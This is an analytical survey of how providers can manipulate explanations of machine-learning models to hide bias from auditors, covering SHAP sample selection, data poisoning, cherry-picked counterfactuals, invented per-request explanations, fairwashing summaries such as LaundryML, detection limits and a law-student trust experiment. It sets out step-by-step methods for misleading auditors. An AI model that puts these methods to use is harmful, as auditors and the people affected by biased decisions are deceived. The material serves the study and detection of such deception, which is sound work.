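|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier arrest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Earlier arrest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If half of the white defendants have an earlier arrest, a representative sample gives race an average of 0.75, while a sample of only people without earlier arrests gives 0.5. The model rates everyone in both samples low-risk, so no test on its outputs could tell the samples apart. An auditor who had the arrest column for the whole group would see the difference immediately.

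The attack works only if the effect of race on the score depends on other features. If race added a fixed amount to every score, it would receive the same attribution against every white reference defendant, and selecting among them would achieve nothing. Laberge and colleagues note that their main method hides one sensitive feature at a time and applies only to the common versions of SHAP that fill in missing features without regard to how features are related. The company would also have nothing to select if the auditor drew the sample.

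Earlier attacks of this kind altered the records. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, attacked partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as an analyst sets one feature to successive values for everyone in a dataset. Their genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered datasets, mixes their columns, adds noise, and retains the versions whose plots come closest to the attacker's target. On a heart disease dataset, it shifted the curve for age much further when the model was complex. On their scaled measure of distance, the curve moved by about 2 for a linear model, 501 for a neural network and 798 for a decision tree. Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, manipulated SHAP on health and finance tasks by altering the data. When Laberge and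 colleagues tried the genetic approach in their own scenario, the auditor's tests systematically caught it, partly because it ignores how features go together and can produce unrealistic people, a weakness they removed by selecting among real records.

Two later papers describe manipulations that require less of an attacker. According to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), ordinary data preparation, such as replacing exact ages with a histogram or encoding race in a particular way, can shift SHAP's importance scores. An auditor would struggle to call such a step fraudulent. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) introduces shuffling attacks that change a model's apparent fairness and undermine SHAP explanations. The attacker can adjust how often the shuffling happens, so the changes can range from almost imperceptible to obvious.

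### Showing one explanation out of several

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed a decision. For example, the bank would have approved your loan if your income had been €10,000 higher. Usually several such changes exist. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years, but not that she would also have got it if she were a man.

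The lender in this story broke its own rule, because it had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes. Hinns and colleagues consider a provider that has a set of models and methods for generating candidate explanations, and a rule that ranks them. They define cherry-picking as reporting any candidate other than the one ranked first. But a provider can look at the candidates before it announces a rule. Suppose the model refuses an application from a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. These are two of the changes that would reverse the refusal.

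| Change | Features changed | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, gender male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The standard rule of changing as few features as possible selects the first change, which reveals the role of gender. Another standard rule, staying as close as possible to the original applicant, selects the second change, which leaves gender out.

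To test whether an auditor could detect manipulation, the researchers generated ten candidate explanations per person for an income model trained on Adult Income. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to minimise distance, an auditor with the full code could rerun the procedure and find better candidates it had passed over. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, there were no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has about a 43% chance of finding nothing ($0.92^{10}\approx 0.43$).

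An auditor who lacks the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, has a harder time detecting manipulation. Hinns and colleagues ran the generator with 100 different seed settings, once allowing it to change any feature and once barring it from changing the sensitive ones. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the manipulated explanations scored better than the honest ones. This can happen because the generator stops at the first valid answer it finds, and restricting the features can steer it away from unnecessary changes.

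Detecting manipulation from the explanations alone is practically hopeless. If the provider may have used any model and any method, any explanation could have come from its procedure, and nobody can show that a better one was left out. Detection can be possible when the provider commits to a simple kind of model. For example, if it claims a linear model but its explanations imply that a high income helps women and hurts men, no linear model on those two features could have produced them.

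A provider has many explanations to choose from because explanation methods often disagree, as SHAP and DiCE did on the income prediction that Bordt and colleagues examined. Hinns and colleagues cite several studies that found disagreement among counterfactual methods and among other kinds. In their own runs, switching between variants of DiCE changed the results more than changing the seeds within one variant. Disagreement also makes a dishonest provider harder to catch, since an auditor whose explanation differs from the provider's learns very little from the difference.

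Selection is more limited than the other attacks because the provider can only choose among statements that are true of its model. For example, the applicant who earns more and works two more years does get the loan. A provider that also controls the model can go further. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a 2021 attack that changes both the model and the inputs, so that slight alterations make it easier for a particular group to reverse the model's decisions while auditors see a fair system.

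### Inventing an explanation for each request

Many people receive explanations from a service they can only reach over the internet. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them some other reason. They cite research showing that Facebook's explanations of why users saw particular adverts were incomplete and could mislead.

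The service can automate the bouncer's lie.

1. It makes the decision $y$ for person $x$ with its biased model.
2. It builds a second model that uses only permitted features and also gives $y$ for this person.
3. It explains the second model and sends the explanation with the decision.

Suppose a lender's rule requires an income of €40,000 from women and €30,000 from men. The lender refuses a woman who earns €35,000. It then deletes the question about sex from the rule and keeps only the branch that applied to her. This leaves a one-line model that refuses anyone who earns less than €40,000. The model is consistent with her income and refusal, and it doesn't mention sex. Le Merrer and Trédan give an algorithm that does this for any decision tree.

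They then prove that no single explanation can expose the lie. Every model that uses only permitted features gives the applicant either her actual decision, $y$, or the opposite one. Reversing all of a model's answers turns one kind of model into the other, so half of all permitted models give $y$, and any of these could be used to justify the decision. The applicant can check that the explanation matches her facts and her decision, but one from any such model passes both checks. The proof does not depend on how good explanation methods are, so better methods would not change the result.

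Comparing two people's explanations can expose a false one. If a man with €35,000 gets the loan and matches the woman on every other permitted feature, the lender's explanation to her must be false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair and show that a model has one exactly when its decisions depend on a forbidden feature. Campaigners already test real bouncers this way, by sending people to the door who differ only in skin colour.

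It is hard to find a pair of applicants who differ only in forbidden features but get different answers. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German Credit and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden. They gave each of 50 applicants the forbidden features of the other 49 in turn. The answer changed in 4.25% of cases when all four features changed together, and in 0.27% when only sex and marital status did. By their count, a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident that no such pair exists. The formula $(1-p)^n=0.01$ gives lower figures of about 107 and 1,700. The service could limit the number of requests or block a user who sends so many.

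These numbers depend on the model, however. Swapping the forbidden features rarely changed these networks' answers. If a model labelled every Black defendant high risk and nobody else, the first pair of defendants who differed only in race would reveal it. The invented explanation is therefore least likely to be exposed when a provider's bias affects few people or its customers never compare their answers. A provider could avoid contradictory explanations by giving everyone the same rule summary of its model, but that summary would be wrong about some decisions.

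## How can an accurate summary make a biased model look fair?

A summary model that imitates a whole black box usually gets a few of its decisions wrong, but it can mislead readers even when it matches every one. Researchers have found two ways to hide a model's bias when summarising it. Lakkaraju and Bastani hid which features a model uses, and Aïvodji and colleagues hid how unequally a model treats two groups. Both looked for summaries with high fidelity, the usual test of whether to trust a summary.

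### What makes a summary misleading

Lakkaraju and Bastani define a misleading explanation by the verdict it produces. A reader sees a summary $E$ of a black box $B$ and decides whether to trust $B$. Let $O(E)$ be 1 if the reader trusts the model after seeing $E$, and 0 otherwise. Let $O^*(B)$ be 1 if the model deserves trust. The explanation is misleading when

$$O(E)\neq O^*(B)$$

This covers a summary that wins trust for a bad model and also one that puts readers off a sound model.

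Lakkaraju and Bastani needed a way to decide whether a model deserves trust. They built their "black box" out of short, readable rules so that they could show the rules to some readers and ask whether they trusted the model. They treated the verdict of people who know how the model works as the correct one. This is a lower standard than a legal ruling, but an experiment can measure it. Almost all the law students who saw the actual rules of the bail model rejected it.

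To predict verdicts before asking anyone, the researchers treat the reader as someone with a checklist. Some features are "desired", meaning that the reader expects to see them, and some are prohibited. The reader doesn't mind either way about the rest. An acceptable summary mentions the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. The reader trusts the model if the summary is acceptable and

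$$L(E,B)\le\epsilon_+$$

where $L(E,B)$ is the share of cases on which the summary and the model disagree, so that fidelity is $1-L(E,B)$, and $\epsilon_+$ is the most disagreement the reader will tolerate. If the same reader saw a model's actual rules, the test would be whether those rules are acceptable. Lakkaraju and Bastani call a summary potentially misleading when the checklist gives one verdict on the summary and another on the model.

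A reader using this checklist doesn't consider whether a permitted feature is a proxy for a prohibited one, and the theorems below depend on that omission.

### A summary that is right every time

The first theorem is that a potentially misleading summary can have a fidelity of 100%. The proof is a single example. Give every person two numbers, a desired feature $x_1$ and a prohibited feature $x_2$. Draw $x_1$ from a bell curve centred on zero, and let $x_2$ always equal $x_1$. The model and the summary are

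$$B(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A checklist reader who saw the model's rule would reject it for using the prohibited feature, but the same reader accepts the summary because it uses only the desired feature. Since $x_1=x_2$ for everyone, the summary and the model always give the same answer, so $L(E,B)=0$.

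In a hypothetical town, every resident of the northern district is Black and every resident of the southern district is white. A bail model labels all Black defendants high risk and nobody else. The summary "defendants from the northern district are high risk" matches the model's label for every defendant in town without mentioning race.

The summary and the model give each defendant the same label, but their labels could differ if a defendant's circumstances changed. A Black defendant who moved south would still be high risk under the model but not under the summary. A court might also treat a rule about race differently from a rule about districts. To tell the rules apart, an auditor would have to test the model on an invented person whose race and district don't match, and a scaffolded classifier is designed to recognise such inputs.

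But the summary doesn't hide the unequal outcomes. Anyone who applied the district rule to the town's population would find that it labels every Black defendant and no white defendant high risk.

### How much fidelity the omission costs

Real features are rarely perfect proxies for each other, so Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem allows for imperfect ones. It puts an upper bound on the fidelity a provider loses by keeping prohibited features out of a summary. Let $B_+$ be the acceptable model closest to $B$, of any complexity, let $E'$ be the best summary of $B_+$, and let $E_+$ be the best acceptable summary of $B_+$. The bound depends on three quantities.

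| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $L(E,B)$ | Disagreement between the model and its best summary, when the summary may use any feature | 0.01 |
| $\epsilon_R=L(B_+,B)$ | Disagreement between the model and its closest acceptable imitation | 0.02 |
| $\epsilon_A=L(E_+,B_+)-L(E',B_+)$ | Extra disagreement from requiring that the summary of $B_+$ be acceptable too | 0.01 |

The paper prints $\epsilon_A$ with the sign reversed. The difference in the table cannot be negative, because $E'$ is the best of all summaries and $E_+$ is the best of only the acceptable ones.

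The proof relies on one fact about disagreement. If two models give different answers on a case, no third model can agree with both of them there. The disagreement between any two models is therefore at most the sum of their disagreements with a third. Some of the inequalities in the printed proof point the wrong way, but the argument works when written like this:

$$\begin{aligned}L(E_+,B)&\le L(E_+,B_+)+\epsilon_R\\&=L(E',B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R\\&\le L(E,B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R\\&\le L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A\end{aligned}$$

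The first line replaces $B$ with $B_+$, which introduces an $\epsilon_R$ term. The second line is the definition of $\epsilon_A$. The third line holds because $E'$ is the best summary of $B_+$, so $E$ cannot be better. The last line replaces $B_+$ with $B$, which introduces a second $\epsilon_R$ term.

With the example values, the total is $0.01+2(0.02)+0.01=0.06$. Among 1,000 defendants, the best summary disagrees with the model on 10 and the acceptable imitation disagrees with it on 20, so the summary and the imitation differ on at most 30. The best acceptable summary of the imitation differs from the imitation on at most 40, and from the original model on at most 60. A reader who accepts 94% fidelity can be misled. The bound assumes that the disagreements never overlap, so the actual disagreement is often lower.

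The theorem's guarantee depends on $\epsilon_R$. Suppose half of all defendants are Black, the model uses only race, and no permitted feature is related to race. Any rule that leaves out race then matches the model half the time, so $\epsilon_R$ is 0.5 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Lakkaraju and Bastani stress the case where $\epsilon_R$ is small because a summary can reconstruct race from permitted features such as postcode.

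The summary's error can also be small without a proxy, if race matters to only a few decisions. A model might have sensible rules plus one clause that counts against Black defendants and changes the label of 2% of all defendants. A summary that omits the clause would agree with the model 98% of the time. In a court system that handled 32,000 defendants, it would misdescribe the treatment of 640 people.

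### Choosing rules that readers like

The bound shows that a misleading summary exists but not how to find one. To find one, Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted MUSE, a method for writing honest summaries. MUSE produces two levels of rules, with an outer condition that picks out part of the population, such as people charged with a felony, and inner rules that assign labels within that part. In an earlier version, described in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017), a person covered by several rules gets the label from the one that agrees with the black box most often. A person covered by none gets the label that the black box most often gives to such people.

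The honest method has three steps.

1. It collects conditions that often occur together in the data, such as "aged 50 or over and has children". These are the candidates for outer conditions and inner rules.
2. It scores sets of rules. A set scores higher if it agrees with the black box, has few conditions, covers many people, seldom applies two rules to the same person, and seldom uses the same feature on both levels. There are also caps on the number of rules, the length of any condition and the number of outer conditions.
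3. It searches for a high-scoring set by dropping and swapping rules for as long as the score improves noticeably. Finding the very best set would take too long.

The misleading version needs only two changes. It deletes every candidate that mentions a prohibited feature, so the search cannot choose one. It also adds a reward for the number of desired features that appear somewhere in the rules:

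$$\text{coverdesired}(R)=\sum_{d\in D}\mathbb{I}\bigl[\,d \text{ appears in at least one rule of } R\,\bigr]$$

$R$ is the set of rules, $D$ is the list of desired features, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The reward depends only on whether a feature appears, so a rule about missed court dates earns the full reward for that feature even if the rule decides very few cases.

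Lakkaraju and Bastani tried this on records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. They first asked the law students which of the 37 recorded features a bail model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and were most in favor of using earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students favored most. It correctly predicted the outcomes for 83% of the defendants held back from training. Some of its rules appear below beside those of the misleading summary.

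| | Actual model | Misleading summary |
|---|---|---|
| Outer conditions | Whether the defendant is African American | Whether the charge is a felony or a misdemeanour, and how many earlier arrests there are |
| A rule for "risky" | African American, male and does not pay rent | Felony charge, a missed court date and at least one earlier arrest |
| A rule for "not risky" | Not African American and no earlier convictions | Misdemeanour charge, at most one earlier arrest, aged 50 or over, has children and no missed court dates |
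| Label if no rule applies | Not risky | Not risky |

The actual model's rules for African American defendants use rent, gender, partner, education, age, children and wages, but not criminal history. But a reader of the summary would conclude that arrests and missed court dates decide most cases.

The summary, which left out race and gender, agreed with the model on 98.2% of the held-back defendants. A summary that could include them agreed on 98.9%. Of the roughly 8,000 defendants held back, the first summary disagreed with the model on about 140 and the second on about 90. A third summary, which left out race, gender and the two desired features, agreed on 97.3%.

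These fidelities are hard to judge because Lakkaraju and Bastani do not report how many defendants the model labels risky. Both sets of rules label a defendant "not risky" by default, and if the model labeled only 5% of defendants risky, a summary that called nobody risky would have 95% fidelity. The results also don't show whether the summary reconstructed race from other features or just failed to reproduce the few decisions that depended on race.

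### LaundryML: searching for a fairer summary

A summary that agrees with a bail model on 98% of cases also reproduces most of its inequality. An auditor who ignored the summary's wording and counted its answers by race would still find a gap. LaundryML, the fairwashing algorithm of Aïvodji and colleagues, is designed to shrink that gap in the summary's answers.

In their scenario, a "suing group" of people complain about unfair decisions, and the company has to explain those decisions with one summary. The researchers point out that regulations which require explanations don't specify what a valid one is, so a dishonest company has room to choose. LaundryML writes the summary as a rule list, which is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. The first rule that fits a person decides the answer. The algorithm looks for lists with a low score on

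$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{error}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

The error is the share of people for whom the list's prediction differs from the black box's, the unfairness is the gap in the list's own predictions, and $K$ is the number of rules. $\lambda$ penalizes long lists, and $\beta$ sets how much fidelity the company will give up for a smaller gap.

Suppose a company can choose between two lists of four rules each, with $\lambda=0.005$.

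| | Error | Gap | Score at $\beta=0$ | Score at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful list | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.080 | 0.115 |
| Flattering list | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.090 |

At $\beta=0$, the search ignores fairness and selects the faithful list. Once $\beta$ passes about 0.27, it selects the flattering list, although that list gets 50% more cases wrong.

A single best list may not suit the company, so LaundryML produces many. It finds the list with the lowest score, then bans each of that list's conditions in turn and finds the best list without that condition. The new lists join a queue, and the algorithm repeats the process with the best list in the queue. Aïvodji and colleagues collected 50 lists for each of 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\lambda$, for up to 600 candidates per dataset. They kept only the lists whose gap was at most half the black box's and picked the one with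 the highest fidelity.

The black boxes were random forests. One predicted whether people in the Adult Income census data earn more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted reoffending in ProPublica's COMPAS data.

| | Model's gap (points) | Summary's gap (points) | Summary's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (gender) | 13 | 5.8 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica (race) | 17 | 8.0 | 74.8% |

The Adult Income result is more convincing than the ProPublica result, because the ProPublica summary was wrong about one defendant in four, and an auditor might well reject a summary that inaccurate.

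LaundryML's objective doesn't restrict which features a list may use, but the fairer-looking lists still relied less on sensitive features than the models they summarized. FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's answers, ranked gender second for the Adult Income model and last for its summary. On the ProPublica data, race fell from fifth to 13th.

The algorithm can also generate a response to one person's complaint. It takes the 10% of the suing group who most resemble that person and generates 50 rule lists for them. Among the lists that give the person the decision they received, it keeps the one with the smallest gap. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women with unfavourable predictions on Adult Income and for 285 Black defendants, each with a gap of more than 5 points among their neighbours. A list that matched the decision existed for all the defendants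 at every setting. For the women, one existed in 93% of cases at $\beta=0.1$ and in every case at $\beta=0.9$, where every woman could receive a list with no gap.

That success is due as much to an easy test as to the algorithm. The list has to be right about only one person. If she was refused, a list that refuses everybody is right about her and has a gap of zero.

In further experiments on Adult Income, the researchers found usable lists for three other measures of fairness and for three other kinds of black box, including a neural network.

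### Why a smaller gap costs so little fidelity

Fidelity counts how many errors a summary makes. The gap depends on who the errors affect and in which direction. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved the exact relation. Code "high risk" as 1 and "low risk" as 0, and let $r_g$ be the average of $E(x)-B(x)$ over the people in group $g$. Then

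$$\text{gap}(E)-\text{gap}(B)=r_1-r_0$$

where each gap is the rate for group 1 minus the rate for group 0. Errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out in $r_g$, while fidelity counts them all.

In a hypothetical example, the model labels 500 of 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants high risk, a gap of 20 percentage points. Each summary below gives the wrong label for 50 people in each group.

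| Errors on Black defendants | Errors on white defendants | High-risk rates | Gap (points) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from high to low | 50 from low to high | 45% and 35% | 10 | 95% |
| 25 in each direction | 25 in each direction | 50% and 30% | 20 | 95% |
| 50 from low to high | 50 from high to low | 55% and 25% | 30 | 95% |

Fidelity is the same in all three cases, even within each group, but the gap ranges from 10 to 30 points. A detection method therefore has to look at the direction of the errors in each group, as the method in *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues) does.

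To shrink the gap by $d$, a summary has to disagree with the model on at least $d$ times the smaller group's share of the population. One changed answer moves a group's rate further if the group is small, so changing answers only in the smaller group takes the fewest changes. In the COMPAS data, 2,454 of the 6,150 Black and white defendants are white. Halving a gap of 26 points this way means changing 13% of the white defendants' labels, or about 320 answers, which is 5% of the total.

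But a provider seldom has to add that many errors. A short list of rules cannot reproduce a complicated model exactly, so even an honest summary gets some of the model's decisions wrong. If it already disagrees with the model on 15% of defendants, the provider can move some of those errors to other defendants so that they narrow the gap, and overall fidelity hardly changes.

Honest summaries can understate the gap too. Shamsabadi and colleagues consider a summary that makes errors at the same rates in both groups. If it labels a share $T$ of the model's high-risk people high risk, and also a share $F$ of the model's low-risk people, then

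$$\text{gap}(E)=(T-F)\cdot\text{gap}(B)$$

With $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$, the 20-point gap in the example shrinks to 16 points without anyone intending it. Ordinary summaries also make more errors for some groups than for others. Balagopalan and colleagues tested four common explanation methods and found that fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups such as men and women. So a summary that is somewhat fairer than its model isn't proof of dishonesty.

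### New people and new models

Aïvodji and colleagues noticed in their first experiments that the flattering summaries had slightly lower fidelity for people outside the suing group. This suggested that an auditor could check a summary by testing it on a second group that the company had never seen. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, they examined whether this check would work.

This time they minimised disagreement with the model while keeping the gap below a limit, and repeated this for 300 limits. They used four datasets, four kinds of black box and three kinds of summary: rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions (formulas that add up weighted features). Besides the gap in outcomes, they tested three measures of unfairness that compare the groups' error rates. They split each dataset at random ten times and averaged the results.

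The logistic regressions in the last column below had less than half of the model's unfairness on each measure.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Model's gap in outcomes (points) | Fidelity of the fairer summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Women and men | 16–17 | above 92% |
| Marketing (bank customers) | Ages 30–60 and others | 9–10 | above 96% |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 24–28 | above 81% |
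| Default Credit (card users) | Women and men | 2–3 | above 90% |

The researchers report that fidelity was only slightly lower than for summaries fitted without a fairness limit. The lower figure for COMPAS is therefore mainly due to logistic regression imitating those models poorly in general. The Default Credit result means little because those models had almost no gap to hide, so halving it removes only about a point.

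The summaries also worked on new people. The company fitted them to the suing group, which was 16.5% of each dataset, and Aïvodji and colleagues then tested them on another 16.5% that the company had not seen. The trade-off between fidelity and unfairness was similar in both groups. This is expected because writing a flattering summary is the same mathematical task as training a fair classifier, with the black box's answers in place of real outcomes. If a fair classifier stays fair on new data, so will the summary. The researchers add that methods for making fair classifiers more robust would narrow the remaining difference between the two groups. A company could then reuse a summary it wrote for one lawsuit to justify later decisions.

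Companies also update their models, and an old summary might not fit a new model. The researchers fitted each summary to one black-box model and measured how often it matched the others. On Adult Income, a logistic regression fitted to a neural network matched that network's predictions 95% of the time and those of three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time.

The inequality behind Lakkaraju and Bastani's bound helps explain this. If a summary disagrees with the old model on 5% of people, and the new model disagrees with the old one on 5%, the summary disagrees with the new model on at most 10%.

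The Adult Income example is a mild test, however. It allowed a gap of up to 5 points in false positives (people with low incomes whom the model predicts to have high ones), and the black boxes' own gap was only about 6 points. On COMPAS, the black boxes' gap is 25 to 31 points, so a 5-point limit requires a much larger reduction. Transfer succeeded in many of the combinations the researchers tried, but not all.

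### Why checking fidelity does not help

An auditor can't choose a fidelity threshold that reliably separates misleading summaries from honest ones. A 90% threshold would accept the summaries that make a biased model look fair on Adult Income and might reject honest ones on COMPAS. Testing the summary on new people or against an updated model doesn't solve this, because fidelity usually drops only a little. Aïvodji and colleagues expect such tests to catch only the minority of manipulated summaries whose fidelity falls sharply.

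Manipulation is possible because, as Hinns and colleagues also note, a model often has many summaries of comparable fidelity that differ in fairness. Statisticians call a collection of almost equally good models a Rashomon set, and Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the risk by finding the smallest fairness gap in this set. If some summary with 95% fidelity has almost no gap, the provider had plenty of room to fairwash, but fairwashing would fail if every such summary had about the same gap as the model. In a comparison of one neural network per dataset, the range of gaps was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income.

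This measures a provider's opportunity to make a biased model look fair, but doesn't show whether the provider did so. It also requires the model's decisions for a large number of people and each person's sex or race. Anyone who has that data can skip the summary and count the model's decisions by sex or race.

Such a count affects the two deceptions differently.

| | Hiding the features | Hiding the gap |
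|---|---|---|
| What the summary gets wrong | Why the model decides as it does | How differently the groups fare |
| How the provider builds it | Deletes rules with sensitive features and rewards welcome ones | Penalises unequal answers |
| Highest possible fidelity | 100%, given a perfect proxy | Always below 100% |
| Sensitive features in the rules | Never | Possible |
| What a count of the model's real decisions would show | About the same gap as in the summary | A larger gap than in the summary |

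Fairwashing with LaundryML works only on an auditor who uses the summary to measure the gap between groups. Counting the model's real decisions would immediately show that its gap differs from the summary's, though the provider could blame the difference on the ordinary errors of a simple summary.

An auditor who compares a summary like the one for the bail model with the model's real decisions will find a close match. A summary with 98.2% fidelity differs from the model on 1.8% of cases, so it can change the gap between two groups of equal size by at most 3.6 points. The provider can then admit the gap and use the summary's rules to attribute it to arrests and missed court dates. An auditor who asked for the explanation to learn whether race caused the gap would get the wrong answer.

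A provider could also combine the methods by barring LaundryML from using any condition that mentions race. The summary would then have a smaller gap than the model and no sensitive features in its rules. Its fidelity would probably be somewhat lower, especially if race affected many decisions and no other feature was a good proxy for it.

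## Did law students trust the biased bail model?

Most law students who read a summary of the biased bail model that left out race and gender said they would deploy it, while almost all who read its actual rules refused. Lakkaraju and Bastani ran this experiment to test whether real readers, as their theory assumes, look for features they welcome and features they object to. The groups were small and each student answered one yes-or-no question, so the experiment supports some conclusions much more firmly than others.

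### The students and the model

All 47 participants were enrolled at a law school. Sixteen reported in-depth knowledge of how courts decide on bail, and 31 reported at least some familiarity. Twenty-seven were men and 20 were women; 25 were white, 15 Asian, five African American and two Hispanic.

In the first phase, all 47 students answered the survey about which features a bail model should use. Lakkaraju and Bastani then wrote a model that these students ought to reject. It used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates. The table lists all its rules.

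| Defendant | "Risky" if | "Not risky" if |
|---|---|---|
| African American | Male and pays no rent, or has no partner at home and no college education | Aged 35 or over with children, or earns at least 70,000 dollars |
| Anyone else | Has an earlier felony and an "active" criminal status | Has no earlier convictions |

The model labels anyone whom no rule covers "not risky".

Suppose police arrest a 25-year-old man for a felony. He has no earlier arrests or convictions, earns little, did not go to college, and lives rent-free with his parents. The model labels him "not risky" if he is white, because he has no convictions, but "risky" if he is Black, because he is a man who pays no rent.

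The model was 83.28% accurate, but it is unclear how good that is because Lakkaraju and Bastani do not report how many of the defendants fled or committed a new crime. For a rough comparison, Cohen and Reaves found in a report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics that about a third of released felony defendants were charged with some misconduct before trial. At that rate, a rule that called everyone safe would be right about 67% of the time, and the model would be a real improvement. If only 17% of the defendants in the bail data misbehaved, the rule would do about as well as the model.

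### What the students read

In the second phase, 41 of the students took part in an online study. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave each of them one of four pages at random. One page contained the model's own rules. The other three contained summaries of the model, written with the method that the previous section explained:

- a candid summary, which could use race and gender as well as the two features the students most wanted;
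- a bare summary, which used none of those four features;
- a tailored summary, which left out race and gender and included jail terms and missed court dates.

The students read that the rules were an explanation, "generated by state-of-the-art ML", of a black box that would help judges decide on bail. The study then asked them whether, going by the explanation, they trusted the black box enough to deploy it. They answered yes or no and gave their reasons in writing, with no time limit.

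The researchers had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations were "only correlational, not causal", meaning that the rules reproduced the model's answers but might not be the reasons for them. A student who took the warning literally would have known that the model could use race even if the explanation didn't mention it.

### The results

| What the student read | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model | Reconstructed count |
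|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Present | Absent | 100% | 9.1% | 1 of 11 |
| Candid summary | Present | Present | 98.9% | 10% | 1 of 10 |
| Bare summary | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% | 7 of 10 |
| Tailored summary | Absent | Present | 98.2% | 88% | 8 of 9 |

The four pages cover every combination of the two pairs of features. About one student in ten would deploy the model when the page showed race and gender, whether or not it also showed the welcome features, while most would deploy it when race and gender were left out. The students' written reasons also indicate that trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared.

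The candid summary is the most useful comparison because the students rejected it as firmly as the model's own rules, even though it came from the same method as the other summaries and included the features they wanted. So the students were not simply more generous towards summaries. Nor did they reject the actual rules only because those rules ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

Lakkaraju and Bastani argue that fidelity cannot explain the differences, because the three summaries had such similar fidelity. That seems right, since the summary with the highest fidelity was also the least popular. But the summaries also differed in other ways. The tailored summary groups defendants by charge and number of arrests, so it looks like something a court might write, while the model's own rules use rent, college and wages. The paper includes only these two rule sets, so readers cannot see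 how prominent race was in the candid summary or how sensible the bare one looked.

The results also fit the checklist theory less well than its inventors suggest. The bare summary omits the desired features, so the theory predicts that students should have rejected it, but 70% of those who read it accepted it. The experiment supports the theory's claim about prohibited features but offers little evidence that readers insist on the desired ones.

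### How strong are the numbers?

Lakkaraju and Bastani report percentages but not group sizes, so the counts in the last column are reconstructed from the percentages. With about ten people per group, 9.1% must be 1 of 11, 10% must be 1 of 10, and 70% must be 7 of 10. The 88% could be 7 of 8 (87.5%) or 8 of 9 (88.9%, cut off rather than rounded). The paper also reports that the tailored summary made students 9.8 times more likely to trust the model, which fits 8 of 9 better because 8/9 divided by 1/11 is 9.8, while 7/8 divided by 1/11 is 9.6.

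These counts add up to 40, one short of the 41 who took part. No split of 41 people gives all four percentages, so either one answer is missing or one of the published figures is slightly off.

On the reconstructed counts, the main contrast is very unlikely to be luck. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, starts by supposing that the page made no difference. In that case, the same 9 of the 20 students in these two groups would have said yes whichever page they received. The test then asks how often dealing out the pages at random would produce a split at least as lopsided as 8 of 9 against 1 of 11, in either direction:

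$$p=\frac{\binom{9}{8}\binom{11}{1}+\binom{9}{9}\binom{11}{0}+\binom{9}{0}\binom{11}{9}}{\binom{20}{9}}=\frac{99+1+55}{167{,}960}\approx 0.0009$$

That is a probability of about 0.001. Even if the missing student read the tailored summary and rejected the model, the probability would rise only to about 0.002. The other comparisons involving race and gender show a difference in the same direction.

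| Comparison | Counts | Fisher exact $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored summary against the model's own rules | 8 of 9, 1 of 11 | 0.001 |
| Tailored summary against candid summary | 8 of 9, 1 of 10 | 0.001 |
| Bare summary against candid summary | 7 of 10, 1 of 10 | 0.02 |
| Both pages without race and gender against both pages with them | 15 of 19, 2 of 21 | 0.00001 |
| Tailored summary against bare summary | 8 of 9, 7 of 10 | 0.58 |

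The result in the last row is weak. The experiment does not show that adding welcome features wins any more trust than removing the unwelcome ones does. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that the tailored summary did better than the bare one because it contained the features the students wanted. But if one more reader of the bare summary had said yes and one fewer reader of the tailored summary had, the bare summary would have led by 80% to 78%.

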